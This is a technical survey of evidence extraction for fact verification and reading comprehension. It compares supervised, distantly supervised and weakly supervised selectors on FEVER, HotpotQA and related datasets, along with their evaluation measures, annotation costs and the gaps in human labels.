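# Extracting evidence for fact verification and reading comprehension: supervised, distantly supervised and weakly supervised methods compared

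## What counts as evidence for a claim or an answer?

Evidence extraction is the task of selecting the sentences in a text that let a person check what a computer system concluded from that text. It is part of two related fields of natural language processing. In fact verification, a system takes a claim and returns a verdict that the text supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. In reading comprehension, a system takes a question and returns an answer. Evidence makes both outputs more useful because a person can check them without reading the whole text.

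A selector chooses the evidence sentences, and a reader gives the verdict or answer from the text it receives. A single model can contain both. Methods for training the selector differ mainly in where they get examples of good evidence. People can mark the examples by hand, or a program can pick out likely ones. Some methods use no such examples and learn only from correct verdicts and answers.

### Checking a claim: FEVER

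Much of the research on claims uses FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims that annotators checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For supported and refuted claims, the annotators also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

One FEVER claim reads "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." A sentence on Wikipedia's page about the Los Angeles riots gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County. A sentence on the page about Los Angeles County calls it the most populous county in the country. The two sentences support the claim only when combined. Researchers call a claim multi-hop if verifying it requires combining facts from two or more sentences or documents. Most FEVER claims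 are simpler, with 16.82% needing more than one sentence and 12.15% needing sentences from more than one page.

The annotators had to judge, without using their own knowledge, whether the chosen sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough information" in such cases unless they found something more explicit.

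Systems usually handle a FEVER claim in three steps, which Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, describe as follows:

1. Document retrieval finds a handful of Wikipedia pages related to the claim.
2. Sentence selection picks the relevant sentences from those pages.
3. Claim verification gives the verdict from the selected sentences.

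For the Rodney King claim, retrieval has to return the page on Los Angeles County, even though the claim never mentions Los Angeles. If retrieval misses that page, no selector can pick the evidence sentence from it.

Errors accumulate across page retrieval, sentence selection and labelling. The original system of Thorne and colleagues kept five pages and then five sentences, ranking both by how many distinctive words they shared with the claim. The retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the development claims that needed evidence, and the selected sentences did so for 44.22%. On the test set, the system gave the right label for 50.91% of claims, but the right label with the right evidence for only 31.87%.

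That system is old and weak by current standards, but its design is still widely used. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe retrieval followed by verification as the dominant approach. When they replaced retrieved evidence with human-annotated evidence, verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, a large effect given that only the evidence changed.

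A system can retrieve the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict, though. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced how their system handled a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes the claim. The language model used as the reader correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". In a set-up where evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly gave "not enough information" for 34 claims, and the reader had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. Scoring only the verdicts or only the evidence would hide this mismatch.

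### Answering a question: HotpotQA

The corresponding dataset for questions is HotpotQA. To collect its 112,779 questions, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that required both. The workers then marked the sentences they had used to reach the answer. In HotpotQA, these sentences are called supporting facts.

Their lead example concerns a musician in the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and asks which band he had played in earlier. The two paragraphs contain eight numbered sentences, and the supporting facts are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7:

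- Sentence 4 introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band.
- Sentence 6 names its frontman, Andrew Wood.
- Sentence 7 reports that Wood died days before the scheduled release of "Apple".
- Sentence 2, in the other paragraph, ties Wood to an earlier band that had broken up.
- Sentence 1 names that band, Malfunkshun.

Only sentence 1 contains the answer. The other four are bridge sentences, which a person needs to get from the question to the answer. Any method that looks for evidence by searching for the answer will have trouble with them.

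Some questions do not form a chain. In a sample of 100, Yang and colleagues classed 27% as comparisons, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. They judged that about 6% could be answered from a single paragraph, despite the instructions. Such questions allow a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right output without the reasoning the task is meant to require.

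HotpotQA has two settings, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order: the two "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw and eight others that a search engine returned for the question. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. The same model scored 66.62 for finding supporting facts on the distractor test set but only 40.69 on the full-wiki test set. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overall decline in performance to the difficulty of retrieving both gold paragraphs.

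Two further datasets recur in this literature:

- MultiRC has about 6,000 questions on more than 800 paragraphs, according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), and each question needs information from several sentences.
- MuSiQue, which Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built to make shortcuts harder, chains two to four simple questions into one and supplies 20 paragraphs, with support marked by paragraph and not by sentence.

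FEVER, too, exists in more than one form. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human-marked evidence into one benchmark. Its version of FEVER drops the "not enough information" claims and gives systems the relevant document. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. Evidence scores on it are far higher than on the original task because it removes the retrieval step and one of the three verdicts, so the two sets of scores should not be compared.

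### Evidence and rationale

Highlighting part of a text can let a reader check whether an output is right, or it can show why the model produced that output, and these two purposes are often confused. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) separates them with an example in which a model has to classify a film review as positive or negative. The review says "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." Horror films tend to get worse ratings than other genres, so the word "horror" predicts a negative review, and a model may well rely on it. But the words that justify calling the review negative are "lacks cohesion", and no expert would cite "horror" as a justification.

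The task determines what counts as evidence, so "lacks cohesion" would still be evidence if no model had read the review. A rationale is the part of the input that a model selects, or that a person marks, as the reason for an output. A model's rationale can consist of good evidence, but it can also be a word that is not good evidence, such as "horror".

A selection can therefore be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Selected sentences are plausible to the extent that they match what people would choose. If the film-review model used "horror" but displays "lacks cohesion", its display is plausible but unfaithful, whereas displaying "horror" would be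 faithful but implausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do real harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also insist that human labels cannot test faithfulness, because people mark what a model *should* have used. Tests of faithfulness have to probe the model, for instance by deleting the selected text and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers have not agreed on a method. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different conclusions across tasks and models.

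Unfaithful evidence can be good enough for a reader who only wants to check a verdict, but judging whether the model will behave well on new claims also requires the evidence to be faithful.

Published work uses the terms for evidence loosely. DeYoung and colleagues use "rationales" for supporting evidence that people marked, while Zhao and colleagues use it for the sentences that lead to an answer. Both meanings cover much of what Pruthi and colleagues call "evidence".

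### Three kinds of supervision

A *supervised* selector learns from gold labels, which people assign to sentences. For the Mother Love Bone question, the training data mark sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the selector learns to rank those above the other sentences in the ten paragraphs.

A *distantly supervised* selector also learns from sentence labels, but a rule or a language model produces these "silver" labels from other information, such as the position of the answer in the text. The simplest rule marks every sentence that contains the answer. On the Mother Love Bone question, that rule marks sentence 1 and misses all four bridge sentences. The rule doesn't work on FEVER, because a verdict such as "supported" is not a phrase in the Wikipedia text.

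A *weakly supervised* selector gets no sentence labels. Its training data contain only the question, the paragraphs and the answer "Malfunkshun", and the model has to infer which sentences matter. Roughly, training favours sets of sentences from which the reader can produce the right answer. This saves annotation work, but it can reward bad selections. In the "horror" example, picking that word helps the reader predict the right label, and nothing in the training data counts against it. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that evidence extraction requires at least some human evidence labels. Their argument concerns single words in film reviews, and it is less clear how often a whole Wikipedia sentence can predict a verdict without bearing on it.

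Authors use different names for these arrangements, and some of the names collide.

| What the training data contain | Term | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels made by people | Supervised | "Strong supervision" (Yang and colleagues); "fully supervised" (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Sentence labels made by a rule or a language model | Distantly supervised | "Semi-supervised" (Zhao and colleagues) |
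| Verdicts or answers only | Weakly supervised | "Distant supervision" (Yang and colleagues); "unsupervised" (Zhao and colleagues) |

The most misleading term is "distant supervision". Yang and colleagues apply it to datasets that give a system the answer but not the facts that lead to it, which is weak supervision in the table's terms. "Semi-supervised" is nearly as misleading, because Zhao and colleagues use it for silver labels, whereas Pruthi and colleagues use it for a small number of human labels added to a large number of ordinary ones. It is safer to classify a method by who or what labelled the sentences than by its name.

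### Measuring evidence against human labels

The usual measures compare selected sentences with gold labels, so they measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

**Sentence precision, recall and F1.** Precision is the share of selected sentences that are gold. Recall is the share of gold sentences that the selector found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Suppose a selector returns sentences 1, 6, 7 and 8 for the Mother Love Bone question, where the gold set is 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Three of its four choices are gold, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the five gold sentences, so recall is 0.60. F1 is therefore 0.67.

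**Exact match** is 1 if the selected set is identical to the gold set and 0 otherwise. The selection above scores 0, as would a selection of all five gold sentences plus one extra.

**Joint F1.** HotpotQA also scores answers by the words they share with the correct answer, and Yang and colleagues combine this score with the evidence score. They multiply answer precision by evidence precision to get joint precision, do the same for recall, and take the harmonic mean of the results. If the system above answers "band Malfunkshun", one of its two words is correct, so answer precision is 0.5 and answer recall is 1. Joint precision is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, joint recall is 1 × 0.60 = 0.60, and joint F1 is 0.46. Joint F1 would equal the evidence F1 of 0.67 if the answer were perfect, and would be 0 if the answer were completely wrong, however good the evidence. Joint exact match requires both the answer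 and the set of sentences to be exactly right. Yang and colleagues' own model reached a joint F1 of 41.37 and a joint exact match of 12.04 in the distractor setting.

In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) ranked competing systems by FEVER score, the share of claims with the right verdict and at least one complete set of evidence. If annotators recorded several alternative sets, any one is enough, but part of a set does not count. A correct "not enough information" verdict needs no evidence, so a system that gave that verdict to every claim would score 33.33% on the balanced test set.

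For the Rodney King claim, which needs two sentences and whose correct verdict is "supported", the measures can come apart:

| Sentences submitted | Verdict | Precision | Recall | Sentence F1 | Counts towards the FEVER score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gold sentences | Supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Both, plus three irrelevant ones | Supported | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | Yes |
| The riots sentence only | Supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
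| Both gold sentences | Refuted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

The system that submits only the riots sentence has a higher sentence F1 than the one that adds irrelevant sentences, but it gets no credit under the FEVER score. That score requires complete evidence and does not penalize irrelevant sentences, up to a limit of five sentences per claim. In the competition, the team Papelo had by far the highest evidence precision, 92.18%, and the highest evidence F1, 64.85%, but came fourth with a FEVER score of 57.36%. The winner, UNC-NLP, had an evidence F1 of 52.96% and a FEVER score of 64.21%.

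Those evidence F1 figures also differ slightly from sentence F1, because the competition's recall counts a claim only when the system has found a complete set. Under that rule, the riots sentence alone has a recall of 0, not 0.50. Papers call both measures "F1".

Some datasets mark phrases instead of sentences. DeYoung and colleagues score a model's phrases by the precision, recall and F1 of individual words. They also measure overlap, which is the number of words that two phrases share divided by the number of words in either. A selected phrase counts as a match if its overlap with a human one is above 0.5. If a person marked "lacks cohesion" and a model selected "that lacks cohesion", the overlap is two words out of three, which is a match.

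All of these scores depend on how much text the annotators marked. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish *sufficient* marking, which covers enough text to justify the output, from *comprehensive* marking, which covers all the text that supports it. If the marking is only sufficient, a selector can lose points for choosing an unmarked sentence that is equally good evidence.

A rise in a joint score does not show whether the verdicts or the evidence improved. Chen and Li (2026) studied this in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, using FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables. They took four trained readers and replaced the evidence from one published system with evidence from a newer one. The joint score rose from 32.41 to 42.02, a gain of 9.61 points, while verdict accuracy rose by only 1.96 points. When they kept the old verdicts and changed only the evidence submitted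 for scoring, the joint score still rose by 7.92 points.

The rules for joint scores also differ between datasets. FEVER doesn't require evidence for a correct "not enough information" verdict, but FEVEROUS does. A system that gives this verdict to every claim therefore gets a third of the marks on FEVER, but none on FEVEROUS unless it also submits annotated evidence.

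## What do human evidence labels cost, and what do they miss?

Gaps in the gold labels can harm both training and evaluation, because supervised selectors learn from the labels and evidence scores are calculated as if the labels were complete. The size of the gaps depends a good deal on how the annotators looked for evidence and how long they had.

### How FEVER's annotators found evidence

Thorne and colleagues trained a team of 50 people for FEVER, 25 of whom only wrote claims. Annotators labelling a claim saw the opening sections of the Wikipedia page on its main subject and the pages linked from that page, and marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. They could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting its address. To refute the claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini", they would need Firth's birthday, 10 September, and a sentence from the page on Gemini that gives its dates in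 May and June.

This arrangement let annotators quickly combine sentences from linked pages. Evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia entered the dataset only if an annotator went looking for it, and there was little time for that. Thorne and colleagues set no hard limit but advised spending no more than two to three minutes on a claim. They also told annotators to add only as much supplementary text as the verdict needed, and to tick only the first sentence when several were equally relevant, as in a list of films.

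### What the labels cost

Labelling 185,445 claims at 2.5 minutes each would take about 7,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. This estimate uses the advised time limit, not measured times. It excludes time spent on writing the claims and on repeat labelling. For one quality check, five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, which would add about 1,250 hours at the same rate.

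Those 7,700 hours covered verdicts as well as evidence. A weakly supervised selector needs the verdicts too, so weak supervision saves only the extra time that marking evidence takes. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, measured that extra time on film reviews. Four annotators classified 50 reviews as positive or negative, marked the phrases that justified a known classification in another 50, and did both at once on a third 50. For three annotators, doing both took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long per kilobyte of text as classifying alone. The fourth took 4.5 times as long, partly because that annotator classified so quickly.

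Zaidan and colleagues think the overhead was low because anyone who classifies a review has already found some reasons and only has to highlight them. They considered their task close to a worst case, since annotators marked an average of 5 to 11 phrases per review to justify a single label. If marking evidence doubled the time on FEVER as well, it would account for about 3,900 of the 7,700 hours. The true share may be smaller, because a FEVER annotator usually has to find the evidence before giving a verdict, and ticking a sentence is quick.

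The sums look different when the verdicts already exist. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had already investigated. Journalists had supplied a verdict on each claim, so most of the annotators' work went into reconstructing the evidence:

1. One annotator extracted the claim from the journalist's article and added any missing context.
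2. Another wrote questions whose answers would settle the claim, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict.
3. A third, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone.

If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the second and third steps. If the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed this second round. The crowdworkers cost €40,835, about €9 per claim. A dataset the size of FEVER would cost about €1.7 million at that rate, although FEVER's claims are much simpler and should be cheaper to check.

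Checking scientific claims requires annotators with specialist knowledge. For the SciFact dataset, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, had 13 people check 1,409 claims against research abstracts. Three were experts in language processing, and the others were undergraduates and graduate students in the life sciences. Each had to pass a ten-question quiz, after which an expert reviewed their work until satisfied that it was reliable. Annotators had almost no searching to do, because the claims came from sentences whose citations pointed to the abstracts most likely to contain the evidence. Even so, when Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) moved to a collection of 500,000 abstracts in *SciFact-Open*, they labelled only whole abstracts because sentence labels cost too much.

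HotpotQA's evidence labels were probably among the cheapest, because each worker had just written the question from two paragraphs and already knew which sentences it relied on. Yang and colleagues paid bonuses based on how many examples a worker produced, both in total and per hour, which rewarded speed more than care.

### How far annotators agree

Agreement on verdicts is usually reported as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. The version reported for AVeriTeC uses 25% because there are four possible verdicts, so its kappa of 0.619 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 71% of the time.

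| Dataset | Where annotators looked | Agreement on verdicts or answers | Agreement on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Linked Wikipedia pages, plus any they added | Kappa 0.6841 | Precision 95.42%, recall 72.36%, against experts |
| HotpotQA | Two paragraphs | Answer F1 91.40 | Joint F1 82.55 (answer and evidence combined) |
| SciFact | One abstract at a time | Kappa 0.75 | Kappa 0.71, sentence by sentence |
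| AVeriTeC | The web | Kappa 0.619 | Wording overlap 0.22 out of 1 |

The figures in the last column come from different measures, so they cannot be ranked. But they fit a pattern in which people choose similar evidence when they have little text to choose from. SciFact's annotators looked at the same few sentences and agreed on evidence nearly as well as on verdicts.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues asked at least three more workers to answer each of 1,000 questions and mark the supporting facts. They scored the original worker against the new response that matched best. Even under that generous rule, the answer and the set of supporting facts both matched exactly for only 52.30% of the questions. Workers agreed less on supporting facts than on answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective.

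Two careful workers can label the Mother Love Bone question differently without either making a mistake. A worker stricter than the original one could leave out two of the five supporting facts, sentences 4 and 6, because sentence 2 already identifies Andrew Wood as a later member of Mother Love Bone and sentence 7 gives the timing of his death. Scored against the original labels, the stricter selection has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, and it fails on exact match.

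The film-review annotators differed in much the same way. They agreed on whether a review was positive or negative at least 92% of the time, but one paid student marked about 5 phrases per review and the other about 10. The second student highlighted at least part of 70% of the first student's phrases, while the first highlighted at least part of only 42% of the second's. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from one person being more thorough than another.

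On the open web, even thorough annotators can find different evidence for the same claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group redo the questions and answers for 100 AVeriTeC claims, paired each question and answer with the closest one from the other group, and scored how similar their wording was. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might record that the country ranked ninth out of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Either could be a valid way to compare South Africa with other countries, but they share few words.

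The average overlap was 0.22, below the 0.25 that Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend as the minimum for counting a system's evidence as correct. Their baseline system scored 0.21, almost the same as the human annotators. But when they examined the low scores, they found that the baseline had chosen the wrong evidence far more often than the annotators, who had often used different sources or phrased equivalent questions differently. A low evidence score on AVeriTeC, which is still used in work such as *ClaimCheck* (2025), therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is wrong.

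### What the annotators left out

Annotators can agree with each other and still all miss the same evidence. To measure how much they missed, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of FEVER to expert annotators and told them to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against the experts' choices, the ordinary annotators' evidence was nearly always valid (95.42% precision) but left out more than a quarter of what the experts found (72.36% recall).

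Most of the low-recall cases involved claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor." For that claim, an expert added 34 sentences, mostly entries from lists of his films. An annotator who followed the instruction to tick only the first of several equivalent sentences would have a recall of about 3%. Part of the missing quarter therefore comes from the instructions rather than carelessness.

Systems that search more widely than the annotators did sometimes find this unmarked evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 claims on which their baseline had lost marks for a wrong verdict or wrong evidence. In 210 of them, or 21.85%, the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had not recorded. Some of those predictions still had the wrong verdict, but their evidence should have scored higher.

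After the 2018 competition, volunteers from the competing teams and three of the organizers checked evidence that the systems had submitted. Thorne and colleagues' first report covered 618 claims and listed 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled as supported or refuted. Of these sets, 280 were single sentences. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong, so the rate of new evidence is probably lower for the whole test set.

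More evidence goes unlabelled as the document collection grows. SciFact limited its collection to 5,183 abstracts because a larger one would contain relevant abstracts that nobody had labelled, and systems would lose marks for finding them. For *SciFact-Open*, Wadden and colleagues ran four claim-checking systems on 279 SciFact claims over 500,000 abstracts, and had annotators check each system's 250 most confident predictions. After duplicates were removed, 251 of the 732 claim-abstract pairs contained evidence. The original dataset had recorded 209 such pairs for these claims.

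Wadden and colleagues also tested how much a system's score drops when the labels leave out evidence that only it found. They rescored each system using only the evidence they would have collected without it. F1 fell by about 15% for three of the four systems, in one case from 50.3 to 42.3. The fourth system's score hardly changed because it had trouble finding new evidence. Later systems face the same disadvantage because nobody has checked the new evidence they find, so Wadden and colleagues advise comparing them with the lower scores.

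### Which omissions matter

Some unmarked sentences repeat evidence already in the labels, while others are needed to complete the evidence. Either kind can cause low recall, but the two distort the scores in opposite directions.

Suppose the labels for "Akshay Kumar is an actor" contain one film entry, but another entry would support the claim equally well. Suppose also that the annotator of the Rodney King claim marked the sentence about the riots but forgot the one about Los Angeles County being the most populous in the country. In each row below, the system gives the correct verdict, "supported".

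| Gold label | Sentences the selector returns | Precision | Recall | Counts towards the FEVER score? | Can a reader check the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One film entry | That entry and an equally good one | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| One film entry | Only the other entry | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Riots sentence only | Riots sentence only | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Riots sentence only | Riots and county sentences | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

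In the Kumar rows, the labelled evidence is sound but incomplete, so the system loses marks and looks worse than it is. A selector trained on labels with the same gap can also learn to reject valid sentences. In the Rodney King rows, the labelled evidence is wrong because it does not establish the claim. A selector that returns only that evidence still gets a perfect score, and one that adds the missing sentence has its precision halved.

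The experts' search was well suited to finding redundant evidence. A smaller check, in which Thorne and colleagues went through 227 examples themselves, is a better guide to insufficient evidence. They judged 91.2% correct. Only 4 examples had the wrong verdict, and most of the incorrect annotations had the right verdict but too little marked evidence to justify it.

Annotators can make this mistake without noticing, because they fill the gap from what they already know. Thorne and colleagues give the example "David Beckham was with United." An annotator might accept a sentence about Beckham playing for Manchester United as evidence, but nothing in that sentence shows that "United" means Manchester United rather than another club or an airline. A system may not know which page the claim came from, as the annotator did.

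AVeriTeC uses a third annotator to guard against this problem. Someone who sees only the recorded evidence, and not the journalist's article, is more likely to notice a missing step. The check can fail because both annotators may know the same background fact, or because two people can reach different verdicts from adequate evidence. It also means paying another person for every claim. Asking people to find every relevant sentence, as FEVER's experts did, would mostly turn up more entries like those in Kumar's filmography.

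Missed evidence can also make the verdict wrong. In FEVER, "not enough information" means that nothing in Wikipedia supports or refutes the claim, but an annotator cannot really establish that in two or three minutes. The volunteers who checked the competition's evidence found 87 claims with this label that Wikipedia did settle, 44 supported and 43 refuted. A system that found the evidence for one of these claims and gave the correct verdict would have received no credit.

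With scientific claims, the missing evidence may contradict the labeled evidence. No claim in the original SciFact had both supporting and refuting abstracts. In *SciFact-Open*, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts had both. One of these was the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the relevant abstracts refuted it, but one reported a possible reduction in thyroid cancer. If the labels had included only that abstract, a system would have received full marks for citing it as support.

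## How do systems learn from human-labelled evidence?

A supervised selector gives each sentence a score, and training raises the scores of sentences that annotators marked as evidence and lowers the rest. The simplest selectors score each sentence on its own, which works well on FEVER and HotpotQA but less well on questions where a sentence becomes relevant only once another sentence is known.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

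Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2019), in *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification*, built a selector of this kind for FEVER. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on FEVER's labels:

1. BERT receives the claim and one candidate sentence together. The title of the Wikipedia page goes in front of the sentence, because many sentences refer to the page's subject only as "he" or "it".
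2. A final layer turns BERT's output into a probability, p, that the sentence is evidence.
3. During training, a loss function compares p with the gold label, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the loss.
4. After training, the selector scores every sentence on the retrieved pages and keeps the best ones.

The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a sentence that annotators marked and 0 for any other, the loss over all training sentences is

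L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each sentence. With natural logarithms, a marked sentence adds 0.11 to the loss if the selector gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the selector gives it 0.1. The figures are reversed for an unmarked sentence, so in both cases confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

Unmarked sentences, called negatives, greatly outnumber marked ones. A HotpotQA question in the distractor setting comes with about 41 sentences, of which usually only two or three are marked. A selector that rejected everything would classify about 94% of the sentences correctly but find no evidence. Most systems therefore train on a sample of the negatives. Soleimani and colleagues used one random negative for every marked sentence.

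Random negatives can be too easy, since most have little to do with the claim. Soleimani and colleagues tried hard negative mining, which draws 64 negatives, scores them all, and trains on the 16 with the highest loss. It made almost no difference, raising the share of gold evidence found in the top five sentences from 88.25% to 88.29%. When labels are as incomplete as FEVER's, the method can also train the selector to reject valid evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, a well-trained selector will give a high probability to a film entry that was not marked as evidence, and mining will then select that entry as a negative because its loss is high.

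They also tried losses that compare a marked sentence with an unmarked one and train the model to score the marked one higher. Recall stayed between 88.07% and 88.32% across all these variants, so the choice of loss hardly affected it. *Warranted Attention* (2026) still uses the same basic method, training a similar language model to pick out HotpotQA's supporting facts from a mixture of hard and random negatives.

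How many sentences to keep matters far more, at least for sentence F1. A selector that always returns five sentences cannot exceed 20% precision on a claim with one gold sentence. Soleimani and colleagues compared this rule with a threshold that drops low-scoring sentences:

| Rule for the same trained selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top five | 25.14 | 88.25 | 39.13 |
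| Keep up to five above a threshold | 38.18 | 88.00 | 53.25 |

The threshold raised F1 by 14 points without changing the model. The full system still used the top five sentences, because recall matters more than precision for the FEVER score. Replacing an older selector with the newer one, with BERT as the reader in both cases, raised the FEVER score on the development set from 69.79 to 71.38.

### Claims with no gold sentences

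About a quarter of FEVER's training claims are labelled "not enough information" and have no gold sentences. This is a minor problem for the selector, since these claims can still supply negative examples. It is a bigger problem for the reader, which has to learn to recognise inadequate evidence even though the dataset contains no examples of it.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of making them up. One paired each of these claims with a sentence from the Wikipedia page that their retrieval system ranked closest to the claim. The other used a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. The results for their better reader were:

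| Source of the substitute sentence | Verdict accuracy, gold evidence supplied | Verdict accuracy, full pipeline | Accuracy with correct evidence required, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest page | 80.82 | 52.09 | 32.57 |
| Random | 88.00 | 50.37 | 23.53 |

Random sentences look better in the first column because a reader can easily identify them as unrelated to the claim. In the full pipeline, though, retrieval returns sentences on the right topic even when they neither support nor refute the claim. A reader trained on random sentences has not seen such examples and tends to label the claim as supported or refuted.

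The gap widens to nine points when the score requires evidence. This is probably because the reader trained on random sentences gives fewer correct "not enough information" verdicts, which count without any evidence. Any gains it makes on supported and refuted claims count only if the pipeline has also found the evidence for them.

Soleimani and colleagues trained their reader on the output of their own retrieval and selection steps, about five sentences per claim. This has the same advantage as the nearest-page method, but to a greater degree, because the training text is the kind the reader will get in use.

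### One model or two

Soleimani and colleagues' system is a pipeline, in which a selector passes the five sentences it chooses to a separately trained reader, which judges them one at a time. The reader returns "supported" if any sentence supports the claim, "refuted" if none supports it but at least one refutes it, and "not enough information" otherwise. This rule probably cannot verify the Rodney King claim, since neither gold sentence is enough by itself. Other pipelines avoid the problem by giving the reader all the selected sentences together.

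Filtering the text helps even large language models. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *Bactrainus*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 as a reader on HotpotQA without training it for the task. The 8-billion-parameter version had an answer F1 of 74.52 when given only the gold sentences and 57.20 when given every supplied paragraph. The 70-billion-parameter version fell further, from 80.04 to 58.61.

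HotpotQA's original baseline trains the selector and reader jointly. One network processes the question and all ten paragraphs and has two kinds of output. One marks where the answer starts and ends, and the other gives each sentence a probability of being evidence, calculated from the network's representation of the sentence's first and last words. Training minimizes both the answer loss and the binary cross-entropy of the sentences. Because both outputs share the lower layers, the sentence labels can improve the answers as well as the evidence.

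Yang and colleagues measured that benefit on the development set in the distractor setting:

| What the model had | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs, trained without sentence labels | 56.19 |
| All ten paragraphs, trained with sentence labels | 58.28 |
| Only the two gold paragraphs | 63.58 |
| Only the gold sentences | 66.98 |

Joint training with the labels raised answer scores by about two points. This was roughly a fifth of the gain from perfect selection, since giving the reader only the gold sentences raised scores by nearly eleven points. Yang and colleagues called their way of using the labels "most likely suboptimal". Without the labels, this model also could not have learned to output supporting facts.

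Later systems came much closer to the upper limit. Barati and colleagues trained the larger Llama model as a reader and got an answer F1 of 90.01 with gold sentences and 89.01 with sentences their selector chose. Imperfect selection lowered F1 by one point, compared with almost nine in 2018. Some of that improvement may come from information already stored in the reader. Before any training on the task, the same Llama model scored 41.85 from the question alone.

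It isn't clear that pipelines are better in general. Barati and colleagues also trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to output both evidence and answer, and it reached a joint F1 of 75.96. Splitting the work between two such models raised this to 77.90, but two models have twice the capacity. In *Locate Then Ask*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) built a system that works through a question in steps. Its joint F1 was slightly higher when they trained the steps together (74.85) than when they trained them separately (74.16).

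A pipeline makes errors easier to trace because people can inspect the selected sentences. But even a good reader cannot use a sentence that the selector discarded.

### Sentences that matter only together

*A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* (Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that a system scoring each sentence independently should get wrong. The question asks where the 44th president of the United States was born. The sentence "Obama was born in Hawaii" answers it only when combined with the sentence identifying Obama as the 44th president. A selector that scores the Hawaii sentence alone has no basis for ranking it above any other sentence about a birthplace, unless the underlying language model already encodes the fact that Obama was the 44th president.

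Sentence 1 of the Mother Love Bone example has the same problem. It says that "Return to Olympus" is the only album by Malfunkshun. It contains the answer but doesn't mention Mother Love Bone, "Apple" or Andrew Wood.

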